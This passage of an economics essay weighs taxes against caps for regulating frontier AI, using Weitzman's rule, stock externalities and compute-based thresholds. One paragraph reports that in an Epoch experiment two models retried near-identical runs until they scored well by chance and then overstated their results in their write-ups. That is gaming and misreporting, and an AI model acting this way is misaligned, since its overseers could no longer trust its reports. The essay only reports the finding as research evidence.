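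Damage may not rise in a straight line even if Epoch's index does, because the index is built from test questions and nobody has worked out how much harm goes with a point. The shape of the trend also depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses the logarithm of METR's time horizon because that makes progress look roughly linear, but the same progress plotted in hours curves sharply upwards. High scores also don't translate directly into useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

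### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The analysis so far has assumed that each unit of activity adds one point of capability. If AI speeds up its own development, later units add more than earlier ones, so expected damage can rise steeply even when the regulator has no idea where the threshold is.

Write q′ for the capability that one more unit of activity adds, and q″ for how fast that amount grows. The slope of marginal damage, per unit of activity, becomes

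d = D × [f′(q) × (q′)² + f(q) × q″].

In the earlier example, where the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, f′ is zero. If each point of capability adds 8 to expected damage, and each unit adds half a point more than the last, d is 8 × 0.5 = 4. W is then 2, and the cap is better by 4. The cap and the price would do equally well if each unit added a quarter of a point more than the last. This seems a better argument for a cap than the cliff, because it needs evidence about the pace of research, which people can measure, rather than about the capability level at which an unprecedented disaster would occur.

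That evidence was mixed in the autumn of 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. Some parts of the research were becoming automated, but people remained involved. On 29 November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Both statements could be true, because AI can help a great deal with parts of a job without making the whole job much faster. His remark, made in an interview about a run of successful launches, is also weaker evidence than a formal assessment.

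In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, Owen and Bye gave each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. They asked the models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its technique slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until they got a better score by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models still fell short of the human method, though they had probably seen the paper in training. Even so, Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and plan to repeat the test. A series of such results would give some evidence about the slope, which a single result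 can't.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest evidence of acceleration. METR's researchers had access to internal data and staff, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. The estimated speedup drops to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

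q″ is positive if AI is helping developers get more capability from each unit of compute. But METR measured a change over time at one company, whereas the formula needs the effect of one more unit of activity at a given time. Outsiders also can't check much of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to measuring a slope, because it compares two models on the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The two models are 7.5 points apart on Epoch's index. The study was a pilot with a single well-defined task, and it measured research speed rather than damage.

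### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments also test directly for the abilities that worry them. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025) reported that the model's biology capabilities significantly exceeded those of human experts, but that it remained below a professional's level at carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI matched or surpassed experts in a growing number of fields.

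These tests measure ability but not the harm that follows from it. A regulator needs the expected harm at two levels of capability to estimate marginal damage, and at three or more to estimate the slope of marginal damage. Grok 4 passed the expert mark in biology and no biological catastrophe followed in the next sixteen months, so expected damage probably does not jump sharply at that mark. Passing it could still have raised the yearly risk by too little to show up in that time.

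Narrower thresholds might be easier to find. A laboratory could in principle establish that a model can guide a beginner through every step of making a particular pathogen, which would give a regulator a much stronger argument for strictly limiting that ability. Knowing where a threshold lies would also help people cooperate to stay below it, as it does for groups in experiments.

Anthropic's experience suggests that it can be hard to tell whether AI has crossed even a narrow threshold, though. The company had set an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. The reviewers couldn't be certain, even though they had seen Anthropic's private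 data and the company had chosen the threshold itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve, so regulators may know less about where such thresholds lie just as AI gets closer to them.

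## What if the same breakthrough raises both profits and danger?

A breakthrough that makes AI more profitable may also make it more dangerous. A tax works badly in that case, because developers respond to the profit and ignore the danger. They expand too much, and in the worst cases expand when they should cut back.

The basic formula leaves out this possibility because Weitzman thought that surprises about damage and about cost were likely to have quite different causes. In his example of air pollution, the cost of cleaning up depends on technology, while the benefit depends partly on the weather. That assumption is much harder to accept for AI, where the same abilities create both the profits and the danger.

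### Adding the connection to the formula

Let λ (lambda) be the amount by which marginal damage shifts, on average, when a surprise raises the private value of another unit by 1. Marginal damage becomes

8 + λθ + d(E − 6).

The best amount of activity is now 6 + (1 − λ)θ/(b + d). Developers don't pay for the extra damage, so with a tax of 8 they still choose 6 + θ/b. The cap still holds them at 6.

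To compare the two, suppose θ is positive and count the θ/b units that developers do under the tax but not under the cap. The first of these is worth (1 − λ)θ more than the damage it does, and the surplus shrinks by b + d with each further unit. The total surplus is

(1 − λ)θ²/b − (b + d)θ²/(2b²) = θ²(1 − W − 2λ)/(2b).

A negative θ gives the same expression, so the tax's expected advantage over the cap is

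Δ = σ²(1 − W − 2λ)/(2b).

The tax wins only if 1 − 2λ is greater than W. Here is the gentle case from before, with b = 2, d = 1 and σ² = 16, so that W is 0.5:

| λ | Best E when θ = +4 | Loss from tax (E = 8) | Loss from cap (E = 6) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 7.73 | 0.11 | 4.51 | Tax, by 4.4 |
| 0 | 7.33 | 0.67 | 2.67 | Tax, by 2 |
| 0.3 | 6.93 | 1.71 | 1.31 | Cap, by 0.4 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Cap, by 6 |
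| 2 | 4.67 | 16.67 | 2.67 | Cap, by 14 |

The tax's advantage of 2 disappears when λ reaches 0.25, and at 0.3 the cap has a small advantage. When λ is 1, value and danger rise by the same amount, so the best level of activity doesn't change and the cap is exactly right. When λ is above 1, danger rises by more than value, so developers should do less after a breakthrough, but under a fixed tax they do more.

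This formula is as old as the basic one. Weitzman gave it in a footnote, using clean air as his example. Under a price, producers clean less when cleaning is expensive, which may be a mistake if clean air is most valuable then. His version subtracts twice the covariance between marginal cost and marginal benefit, which is λσ² in the model here.

Economists made little use of the footnote for two decades, and generally held that uncertainty about benefits was irrelevant to the choice. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, argued that this could be wrong in practice, because plausible numbers change the recommendation from a price to a quantity. He thought the opposite reversal less likely, and the formula shows one reason why. As long as marginal damage doesn't fall as activity grows, W can't be below zero, so a cap is always better than a tax when λ is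 above 0.5. But W has no upper limit, so no negative value of λ guarantees that a tax is better. In the steep case, where W is 3, a tax is better only if λ is below −1.

Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, derives the same test for an industry with very many firms. He also repeats Stavins's example that preventing ozone costs more on sunny days, when more people are also outdoors breathing it.

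### Which way do AI's surprises point?

Only surprises count towards θ. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing needed to classify images with 93% accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. A regulator that knows about such a trend can allow for it when setting the tax or the cap, but not for a sudden departure from it.

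Let E be training compute, counted in operations. The signs below are all based on argument, though some measurements also support one link in the first row.

| Surprise | Private value of another unit | Danger of another unit | Sign of λ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient training method | Up | Up | Positive | Argued, one link measured |
| Safety advance | Up, if customers want reliability | Down | Usually negative | Argued |
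| Cheaper chips | Up | Up, if less careful developers join in | Zero or positive | Argued |
| Rival's release | Up or down | Up or down | Unclear | Argued |
| New dangerous use | Little change | Up | Near zero | Argued |

A better training method produces a more capable model from the same compute. Pilz and colleagues expect that this lets each developer reach a higher level of performance and lets more developers afford any given level. The first effect makes an additional unit of compute more valuable to its owner, and both effects make it more dangerous. The gain in value is small for tasks that AI already does about as well as anyone needs. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better way to train them is worth very little.

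The sign in the first row would be less certain if more capable models were also better behaved. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how inclined models are to act dangerously in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety across models. This result compares existing models' behaviour in tests, so it can't give a value for λ, but it is evidence against the idea that extra capability brings enough extra safety to cancel the danger.

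Cheaper chips are a weaker case because they lower the cost of an operation without changing what a given developer can do with it. The danger comes from newcomers who can now afford a powerful model, some of whom will be careless or malicious. Pilz and colleagues think the leading developers might offset part of this danger by using stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this would work as well in biotechnology.

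A tax works best when a safety advance also makes models more profitable. A reliable way to stop models deceiving their users, for example, would make them easier to sell and less dangerous, so developers would be right to expand. But some safety methods, such as making a model wait for human approval at every step, make it less useful and so less profitable. If developers have to adopt such a method, value and danger fall together, which makes λ positive.

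A rival's release could raise or lower the profit and the danger from a developer's next training run. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small lead may bring outsized rewards where models compete directly, as in trading or law. A developer that has just fallen behind therefore has a lot to gain from another training run and a reason to rush its testing. One that has fallen far behind may give up. If the rival has published its model for anyone to download, another model of the same ability adds less danger than it would have before.

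Discovering a new dangerous use often has no effect on λ. Suppose somebody shows that existing models can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Hardly any paying customers want this, so the value of training stays about the same. The regulator should tighten whichever rule it has, but it has no new reason to prefer a cap. Hacking is different, because the same skill finds flaws for attackers and for paying defenders. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) mentions disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

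The overall λ is an average of the separate surprises' λs, weighted by how much each surprise contributes to the variance of θ. If training methods contribute 12 of the 16 with a λ of 0.5, and safety advances contribute 4 with a λ of −0.3, the average is 0.3. The overall λ therefore depends heavily on which kind of news moves AI profits most. If it is news about capability, as seems likely, the overall λ is probably positive.

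### How large could λ be?

Acemoglu and Lensman study how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. They assume that the harm is proportional to the technology's quality, because misuse draws on the same abilities as use. If the potential harm is large, adoption should then be slower when progress is faster. This is partly because the harm also grows faster, and partly because more of the benefit lies in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices little of it.

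The regulator in their model knows how fast the technology is improving, and taxes that differ by sector can achieve the best outcome, so their result is not an argument for caps. But for a regulator that doesn't know what is coming, their assumption about harm favors a cap. At the target of E = 6, private value and marginal damage are both 8. A breakthrough that raised both by half would raise each by 4, so λ would be 1 and a cap would be ideal.

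In practice λ would be lower, because the private value of 8 is what remains after the developer has paid for chips and electricity. Suppose the last unit earns 24 and costs 16. A 10% improvement in quality then adds 2.4 to its private value and 0.8 to its damage, which makes λ one third. With W at 0.5, the cap would still do better than the tax unless costs exceeded three-quarters of what the unit earned. This result depends mostly on the assumption that harm grows in proportion to quality, which could easily be wrong. If better defences kept harm growing at half the rate of quality, λ would be one sixth and the tax would do better.

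λ could also be large because people disagree far more about AI's dangers than about its profits. It equals the correlation between damage surprises and value surprises, multiplied by the spread of the damage surprises and divided by the spread of the value surprises, so it can exceed 1. Even a weak correlation could therefore decide whether a tax or a cap is better. If damage surprises have a standard deviation of 20, against 4 for value, a correlation of 0.1 gives a λ of 0.5. In the gentle case, that turns the tax's advantage of 2 into an advantage of 2 for the cap. A correlation of −0.1 would raise the tax's advantage to 6. Nobody can measure AI's dangers well enough to tell those two correlations apart, so the choice has to rest mostly on the argument about the sign.

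### A few developers with private knowledge

So far each developer has taken the permit price as given. Karp instead models an industry with a few firms, each large enough to affect the outcome. Each firm sees a surprise with two parts, one common to the industry and one specific to the firm. Only the common part is connected with the damage.

Under a cap, each firm bids less than its permits are worth, to keep the price down. Total activity stays at the cap, but some permits go to the wrong firms. Karp's equations imply that when one of five firms has better news than the others, it gets only three-quarters of the extra permits it should get. With three firms, it gets half. The loss is about 6% of the possible gain from trading permits when there are five firms, and 25% when there are three.

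Under a tax, concentration has some benefit if firms bear the damage themselves, as they do in Karp's model. In the main version, they bear all of it. A firm that bears a fifth of the damage has its own reason to hold back after a surprise that raises both profits and danger. In the example with λ = 0.3, the cap leads by 0.4. If five firms bear all the damage and receive the same surprise, and the regulator adjusts the tax to keep average activity at 6, the tax leads by 0.4 instead.

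This doesn't fit AI developers. The owners in the earlier $20 trillion example would bear only 2.5% of the loss. If each of five developers bore that share, the cap's advantage would still be nearly 0.3. The tax would match the cap only if the five together bore over 40% of the world's losses. Karp notes that his model can allow for damage to outsiders, and for AI that adjustment removes most of the benefit of concentration.

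Private knowledge matters more. Karp finds that when W is below 1, a tax does better relative to a cap as firms' separate surprises grow relative to the common one. The separate surprises partly cancel out, as before, and they are also unrelated to the danger. With five developers that bear none of the damage, W at 0.5 and λ at 0.3, the cap is better only if the correlation between their surprises is above about 0.6. The correlation among frontier developers is probably higher than that, but not by so much that a regulator could ignore the question.

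Some of Karp's other assumptions suit AI less well. The firms in his model are alike and learn about the danger only through their own costs, whereas AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and may know much that they don't publish. He also assumes that the cap always binds and that no firm stops completely. This excludes very lax rules and near-bans, though some people who fear a catastrophe want a near-ban.

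Karp argues that positive correlation between cost and damage is the leading case. Most of Stavins's examples support this, but Karp's main reason comes from climate change. A change that makes it cheaper to cut emissions today usually means that future cuts will be cheaper too. Future emissions will then be lower, and so will the damage from a tonne emitted now. Cost and damage therefore move together even if no single event affects both directly. This happens because carbon dioxide stays in the air, so the argument applies to AI only if the risk from AI also accumulates.

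## Does AI risk accumulate?

Some AI risk accumulates, because a published model and the knowledge of how to train it remain available. Other risk does not, since a chatbot that helps fraudsters stops doing harm when its owner switches it off. Harm that depends on an accumulated total is a stock externality, and carbon dioxide in the air is the standard example. Harm that depends on current activity, such as noise, is a flow externality. The distinction matters because the best-known use of Weitzman's rule, the case for taxing carbon instead of capping it, relies on the harm coming from a stock.

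### Why economists preferred a carbon tax

*Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 1998) reports that in 1998 the extra carbon people had put into the air was 34 times what that year's emissions added. One year therefore raised the total by about 3%. If marginal damage rises in proportion to the total, the last tonne of the year does only about 3% more harm than the first, so marginal damage is nearly flat within the year. The cost of cutting another tonne, however, climbs from almost nothing to a great deal as a country cuts more of its yearly emissions. W is therefore close to zero, and a tax is better than a quantity limit.

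Persistence pulls the other way. If a tax lets through too much carbon in a boom year, the excess does harm every year until it decays. Let r be the yearly discount rate and k the share of the stock that disappears each year. If damages don't otherwise grow, W has to be multiplied by

(1 + r)/((1 + r) − (1 − k)²).

For noise, k and the multiplier are both 1, so the rule is the same as Weitzman's. For a harm that never fades, the multiplier is 21 when r is 5%. With Newell and Pizer's figures for carbon, in which damages grow with the economy, it is about 25.

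Even that hardly matters, because the two slopes are so far apart. Newell and Pizer find that the damage slope would have to be 7,300 times steeper for a one-year cap to match a one-year tax. They estimate that the tax's net benefit exceeds the best cap's by $520 million in the first year, when the cap would have a net benefit of only $225 million. If the policy stays fixed for 40 years, the difference grows to $35 billion, although the damage slope would then have to be only 360 times steeper for the two policies to do equally well.

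Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, also find that a tax is better than a cap. They estimate that the ratio of the damage slope to the cost slope is at most 0.00002. A cap would be better only if the ratio were above 0.04 when the regulator fixes the whole path of the tax in advance, or above 0.535 when it revises the tax every year. With ten-year intervals instead of one-year intervals, these thresholds fall to 0.0044 and 0.009, so frequent revision helps the tax. *Taxes and Quotas for a Stock Pollutant with Multiplicative Uncertainty* (2000), their companion paper, finds that the tax's advantage is much greater still when the uncertainty is about the slope of the cost curve.

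Newell and Pizer also offer a consistency test. If damage is steep enough to justify a cap, it is usually steep enough to justify cutting emissions by 40% or more. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, failed this test because it set fixed limits but would have cut global emissions by only about 5%. The test does not apply when the stock is less than 20 times the yearly flow, or when the damage slope grows over 10% a year faster than the cost slope.

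### Surprises that last

The case for a carbon tax is much weaker if cost surprises are permanent. Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *Stocks & Shocks*, start with a country that wants to keep its total emissions over many periods to a fixed amount as cheaply as possible. If a strike or a dry summer changes the cost of cutting emissions for one period, the country should emit more when cutting is expensive and less when it is cheap. With nine periods still to come, emissions should absorb 90% of the surprise and the price only 10%, which is roughly what a tax achieves. But if a new technology changes the cost in every period equally, there is no cheaper period to move emissions to. The emissions path should stay as planned and the price should absorb the whole surprise, as under a cap.

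Their second example weighs costs against damage and fits the model used here. Suppose damage depends on total activity over ten years, and each unit added to the total raises marginal damage by 0.5. The regulator sets this year's rule without knowing θ, then learns θ and chooses the best amount for the other nine years.

If θ lasts one year, the regulator can make up for an overshoot by trimming a little from each later year. An extra unit this year then raises marginal damage by only 0.15, and the tax does better by 3.7. If θ lasts all ten years, a surprise of +4 makes activity more valuable in the later years too, so the regulator rightly allows more of it. That raises the ten-year total, and the marginal damage of a unit this year rises from 8 to 10.8 even without any extra activity this year. The cap then does better by 1.8. The tax does better at any damage slope when surprises are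 temporary, but only at slopes below b/10 (0.2 here) when they are permanent.

Parsons and Taschini conclude that a tax is not automatically better than a cap for a stock pollutant, and that the choice again depends on measurement. They also point out that firms can deal with temporary surprises under a cap if they may save permits for later years or borrow from those years.

Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, do the measurement for carbon. A lasting surprise produces a positive λ, the cost-damage correlation of the previous section, and slow adoption makes it larger. When few firms take up a new technology at first, costs change little now but a lot later. With rules that last five years, a cap is better in their main scenario if firms adopt less than 30% of an innovation in that time. Their own estimate, from data on green patents, is about 30%, so the choice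 between a tax and a cap now looks close, despite the old consensus for a carbon tax. If they give the future more weight, by lowering the rate of pure time preference from 1.5% to 0.5%, a cap is better in every scenario they try. Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, extend the argument to two economies that share a pollutant, and again find that shifts in costs and damages matter as much as the slopes.

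The surprises that matter most in AI also look permanent. A failed training run sets one company back by a few months, but a better training method can be used from then on. If the danger from AI accumulates, a breakthrough favours a cap even if it doesn't make any single model more dangerous, because it leads to more AI in every later year.

### What builds up

| Source of risk | Stock or flow | What reduces it |
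|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Stock | Wear, obsolescence, switching them off |
| Knowledge of training methods | Stock | Almost nothing |
| Published model weights | Stock | Better defences, but no recall |
| Highest capability reached | Stock | Deleting every copy, if that is possible |
| Use of deployed models | Flow | Ending the service |
| Research and training runs | Flow that leaves a stock | Stopping the run, but its results remain |
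| Rapid improvement | Depends on speed | Slowing down |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. A company can therefore withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one that other people have downloaded.

The rate of decay makes a large difference. Suppose the gentle slope, d = 1, describes the damage done in each year, so that W is 0.5 before allowing for persistence. If the danger falls by a fifth every year, as it might with chips, the multiplier is 2.6 and W rises to 1.3. If the danger never fades, as with knowledge, W rises to 10.5. A cap is better in both cases, though only narrowly for chips.

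Models and instructions can become less dangerous even while they remain available. An old model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as programmers fix the flaws it can find. Instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous until somebody develops a vaccine or treatment, which may take years. The same published weights could therefore have a high decay rate k for hacking and a very low one for biology.

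### A year of AI and a year of carbon

AI differs most from carbon in how fast the total grows. If yearly training compute grows by a factor of g, and has always done so, the latest year makes up

1 − 1/g

of all the training compute ever used. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, measured growth between 2010 and May 2024. At g = 4, the latest year accounts for 75% of the total, compared with 3% for carbon. Their estimate is for individual frontier models, and the industry's total may have grown at a different rate, but even a doubling each year would make the share 50%.

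The usual reason for a flat damage curve therefore fails, but a cap isn't necessarily better. In the model, E is 6 and marginal damage is 8 at the target. If marginal damage is proportional to the accumulated total and E is 3% of that total, d is 0.04 and the tax outperforms the cap by 3.9. Even if E is 75% of the total, which makes d equal to 1 as in the familiar gentle case, the tax is still better by 2.

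For a cap to win, marginal damage has to rise faster than the total does:

| | Latest year's share of the total | Power of the total at which tax and cap tie |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, 1998 | 3% | 50 |
| AI, g = 2 | 50% | 3 |
| AI, g = 4 | 75% | 2 |
| AI, g = 5 | 80% | 1.9 |

With carbon's share, a cap would be better than a price only if marginal damage rose with more than the fiftieth power of the total, which nobody believes. For AI at g = 4, it only has to rise faster than the square of the total. That is a strong assumption but not an absurd one, particularly if AI is speeding up its own development. Newell and Pizer's consistency test doesn't help here, because it requires the total from earlier years to be 20 times what the latest year adds, and at g = 4 it is only a third.

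Revising an AI tax more often could in principle restore the flat curve, but a regulator would have to reset it about every eight days for each period to add as small a share to the total as a year of emissions adds to the carbon in the air.

Fast growth also favours the tax in one way. If it continues, this year's compute will be only 19% of the total a year from now and 5% the year after, so an overshoot this year would matter little to a harm that depends on the total several years ahead. The 75% figure applies to harm that comes soon.

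Newell and Pizer advise using a tax while a threshold, such as the melting of the polar ice caps, is far off and a quantity limit when it is close. A carbon regulator may have decades to make that switch. If yearly training compute grows fourfold each year, it rises about a thousandfold in five years, so a five-year tax could begin well short of a threshold and end well past it.

### When a private model becomes public

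A regulator can stop a dangerous ability while it exists only on one company's computers, but not after similar weights are public, so it has to act before somebody publishes a comparable model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this happens six months after the closed model is released, and that the regulator revises its rules once a year. About half the time, an ability that the regulator notices in a newly released closed model will be public before the next revision.

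A regulator that could inspect models before they went on sale would have more time. Fast copying also weakens one argument for a cap. In Karp and Traeger's analysis, slow adoption strengthens the case for quotas, so this effect shrinks as AI developers take up each other's advances faster.

Publishing a model's weights also removes the regulator's chance to correct a mistake. In the ten-year example, a tax did well against temporary surprises because the regulator could cut back in later years to make up for an overshoot. In the steep case (d = 6) with a one-year surprise, the tax does better than the cap by 3.6 if the regulator can make up for the overshoot, but worse by 8, as in the basic model, if it can't. A developer can't offset a published model by publishing fewer models later, the way a country can offset an extra tonne of carbon by emitting a tonne less the next year. This irreversibility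 seems a better argument for a cap than accumulation alone.

Karp also argues that the strictness of the rules affects the choice between a tax and a cap only if the harm accumulates. In that case, expecting lax rules in future makes today's damage curve steeper, which favours a cap now. So if AI risk accumulates, someone who doubts that governments will ever regulate AI firmly has more reason to want a cap today.

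Harm from published AI models doesn't add up the way harm from tonnes of carbon does, because a second model with the same dangerous ability adds little to the harm from the first. Limiting the number of published models wouldn't prevent that harm, since one release is enough to cause it, so the rule has to stop the first release of a model with that ability.

### Harm that depends on speed

Some harm depends on how fast AI improves, regardless of the level it has reached. Software companies need time to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and safety researchers need time to study one model before the next replaces it. If the damage comes from the year's gain in capability, it depends only on that year's activity. Weitzman's original comparison of slopes then applies without any multiplier, and a lasting surprise doesn't shift the damage in later years.

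Delay also helps more against this kind of harm. If every country emitted the same carbon a year later, the total in the air decades from now would be almost the same. A year's delay in AI might likewise leave the world with the same models and knowledge eventually, but it would give people another year to prepare for them. The speed limits that Amodei and Lifland discuss could therefore reduce the risk even if they did not change the final stock of models and knowledge.

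## What should be taxed or capped?

So far E has stood for "the regulated activity" in any convenient unit, but a law has to name something an inspector can count. This regulatory base is what the government taxes or caps. A good base tracks the risk closely, is easy to measure, and leaves firms no easy way to switch to something just as dangerous that the rule doesn't cover.

| Base | Does it track risk? | Can anyone measure it? | Can firms shift away from it? |
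|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Loosely | Yes | Partly, through better algorithms or computing abroad |
| Training compute | Less well each year | Mostly, with disputes over what counts | Easily |
| Compute spent on research | Fairly well | Only with auditors inside the company | Partly, by relabelling work |
| Measured capability | Well, for the abilities tested | Only once a model exists | Partly, by training for the test |
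| Estimated risk | Exactly, if the estimate is right | Badly | Only by swaying the assessors |
| The company as a whole | Loosely | Yes, from its accounts | With difficulty |

No option in the table does well on all three tests. Compute used for research looks like the best compromise for now, although the auditing it needs has only been proposed.

### Chips and training compute

Chips are physical objects, and few companies own very many. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure computing resources by operations per second, by memory or by the connections between machines. But the same chip can train a new model, answer customers or screen for misuse, and a chip tax would be the same for each use. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company under no limits, about a third of the compute sits idle or is used for something other than making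 models more capable. A chip tax would fall on that third too, and would give the company no reason to move chips from research to serving customers.

Training compute is a narrower base. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that it is the best first filter for finding models that need scrutiny, because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. The paper also calls it an imperfect proxy for risk. This imperfection matters less for a filter, which only sorts models into two groups, than for a tax or a cap, which has to get the amount right.

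Existing laws use training compute to determine where extra duties apply. The EU AI Act places them on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the federal AI Diffusion Framework as also using 10²⁶ to identify "controlled models", but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. The European and Californian thresholds aren't caps, since a developer can exceed them by any amount if it meets the duties.

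### How a limit on operations goes out of date

Developers keep finding better algorithms that get more out of each operation. Effective compute is compute adjusted for these improvements. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed FLOP cap allows three times the effective compute after one year and nine times after two.

The true rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Pilz, Heim and Brown report a nine-month halving time for image classifiers, which is equivalent to 2.5 times a year, or a little over six times in two years. That figure is old and describes a different kind of AI. The rate may also have risen sharply since then, as METR found that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled. If algorithmic progress has doubled its pace from three times a year, the rate is now nine times a year, and a two-year-old cap would allow 81 times as much effective compute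 as its designers intended.

A tax on operations also goes out of date, but more gradually than a cap. In the usual model with d = 1, suppose that developers value effective compute as before. After a year of threefold progress, a tax of 8 per operation comes to 2.67 per effective unit, and developers expand from 6 effective units to 8.7. After two years they reach 9.6, close to the 10 they would choose with no rule at all. A cap of 6 operations allows 18 effective units after one year, more than developers want, so it no longer restrains them. In reality developers want more effective compute every year, so a cap would bind for longer, but at a rising level of danger.

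The regulator can plan for the drift it expects by announcing a cap that falls by two-thirds a year or a tax per operation that triples each year, but surprises are harder to plan for. Suppose it plans for threefold progress a year. If progress is only 2.5-fold, the falling cap holds effective compute to 4.2 units after two years instead of 6, which prevents some valuable work. If progress is ninefold, the cap allows 54 units. A falling limit also reaches smaller and smaller developers, since a limit that starts at 10²⁶ operations and falls by two-thirds a year passes 10²⁵ in just over two years. A cap on operations gives developers another reason to improve efficiency.

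Keeping the threshold fixed doesn't exempt small developers for long either. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models, while still missing a dangerous model trained with less compute.

A threshold based on training compute can miss capable small models. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and the much smaller o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell outside the bill. A model also does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, so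 a developer under a training cap can spend its compute at run time instead, or run dozens of small models together on one problem.

Another way around a tax or cap on training compute is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The second model's training run can be small because someone else has already paid for the expensive training. Lifland and colleagues think much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American companies discovered. They put the American lead at four to eight months, but guess that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped advancing, because it would have nothing new to copy.

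A regulator could try to widen the definition of training compute to cover all this. Ball and Ramakrishnan list the questions it would have to answer. Does the compute used to produce artificial training data count? What about a run that failed and had to restart? If a model keeps learning after its release, is every conversation part of its training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, is a small model with that design covered too? These questions can be answered, but the answers will differ between states, and companies will prefer the ones that keep their models just below the threshold.

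In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) also warn that such ambiguities create loopholes. They add that accounting rules shouldn't discourage developers from reducing risk. For example, if the computing used for safety tests counts towards a cap, a developer can train a larger model by testing less.

### The company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and expect that list to change much more slowly than the models do.

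They also argue that some dangers don't belong to any single model. A spy might steal a powerful algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep a model under control. A company might own one model that is a very capable agent but knows nothing secret about pathogens, and a weaker one that has the knowledge but can't act on it. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but the two could be dangerous together. They compare AI with banking, where American regulators supervise many institutions as wholes because their products change quickly, whereas a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory.

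This seems right as a way of deciding who has to follow the rules. SB 53 already does this in part, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But a company's total spending would be a poor base for a tax or a cap, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose using it as one. A dollar spent on safety research would be taxed the same as a dollar spent on a larger training run, and a developer that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would pay very little tax.

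### Accounting for research compute

Larsen and Dean propose a ceiling on the compute that a company spends on improving capabilities, a base that lies between these two. This compute is hard to distinguish from the rest of the company's compute.

Their scheme begins with a log in which the company records every job's hours of chip time, the type of chip, when the job ran and who ran it. For research jobs, the company also logs the code, the data and links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer use, it logs the account, the model and whether the output is later used for training.

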